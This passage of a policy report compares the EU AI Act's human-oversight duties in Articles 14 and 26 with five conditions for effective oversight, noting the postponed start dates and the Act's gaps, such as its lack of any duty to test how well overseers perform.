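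Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to follow its instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

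These rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending law postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in listed areas such as benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some systems already on the market have a grace period.

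The table compares the two articles with the five conditions.

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support | A limit on caseload, and on what overseers must answer for |
| Operator contestability | The ability to interpret, reject and reverse outputs | A duty to show the reasons that could defeat a particular verdict |
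| Explicit norms | Use according to the provider's instructions | A duty on the deployer to write down its own norms |
| Oversight before and after | Effective oversight during use, and monitoring by the deployer | An explicit duty to set and revise an agenda |
| Checks on overseers | Two people to confirm some biometric identifications | Any general duty to test how well overseers perform |

The Act comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. "Necessary support" could include enough time for proper checks, but the Act doesn't say so. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, possibly including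 Article 14, for AI in certain products where other EU rules already give equivalent protection.

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14, and that writing an agenda could count as one of the organisational measures in Article 26. They also note that legal uncertainty could discourage deployers from writing one. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the heavier duties of a provider, and it is unclear whether writing a detailed agenda could count as such a modification.

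The largest omission is a requirement to check how well the overseers perform. The two-person rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face from a camera in a public place, and has exceptions for police and border authorities. For a benefits system, Article 14 requires a design that allows effective oversight, and Article 26 requires a competent person to carry it out. Neither article expressly requires the agency to measure what share of the errors in her files its reviewer catches.
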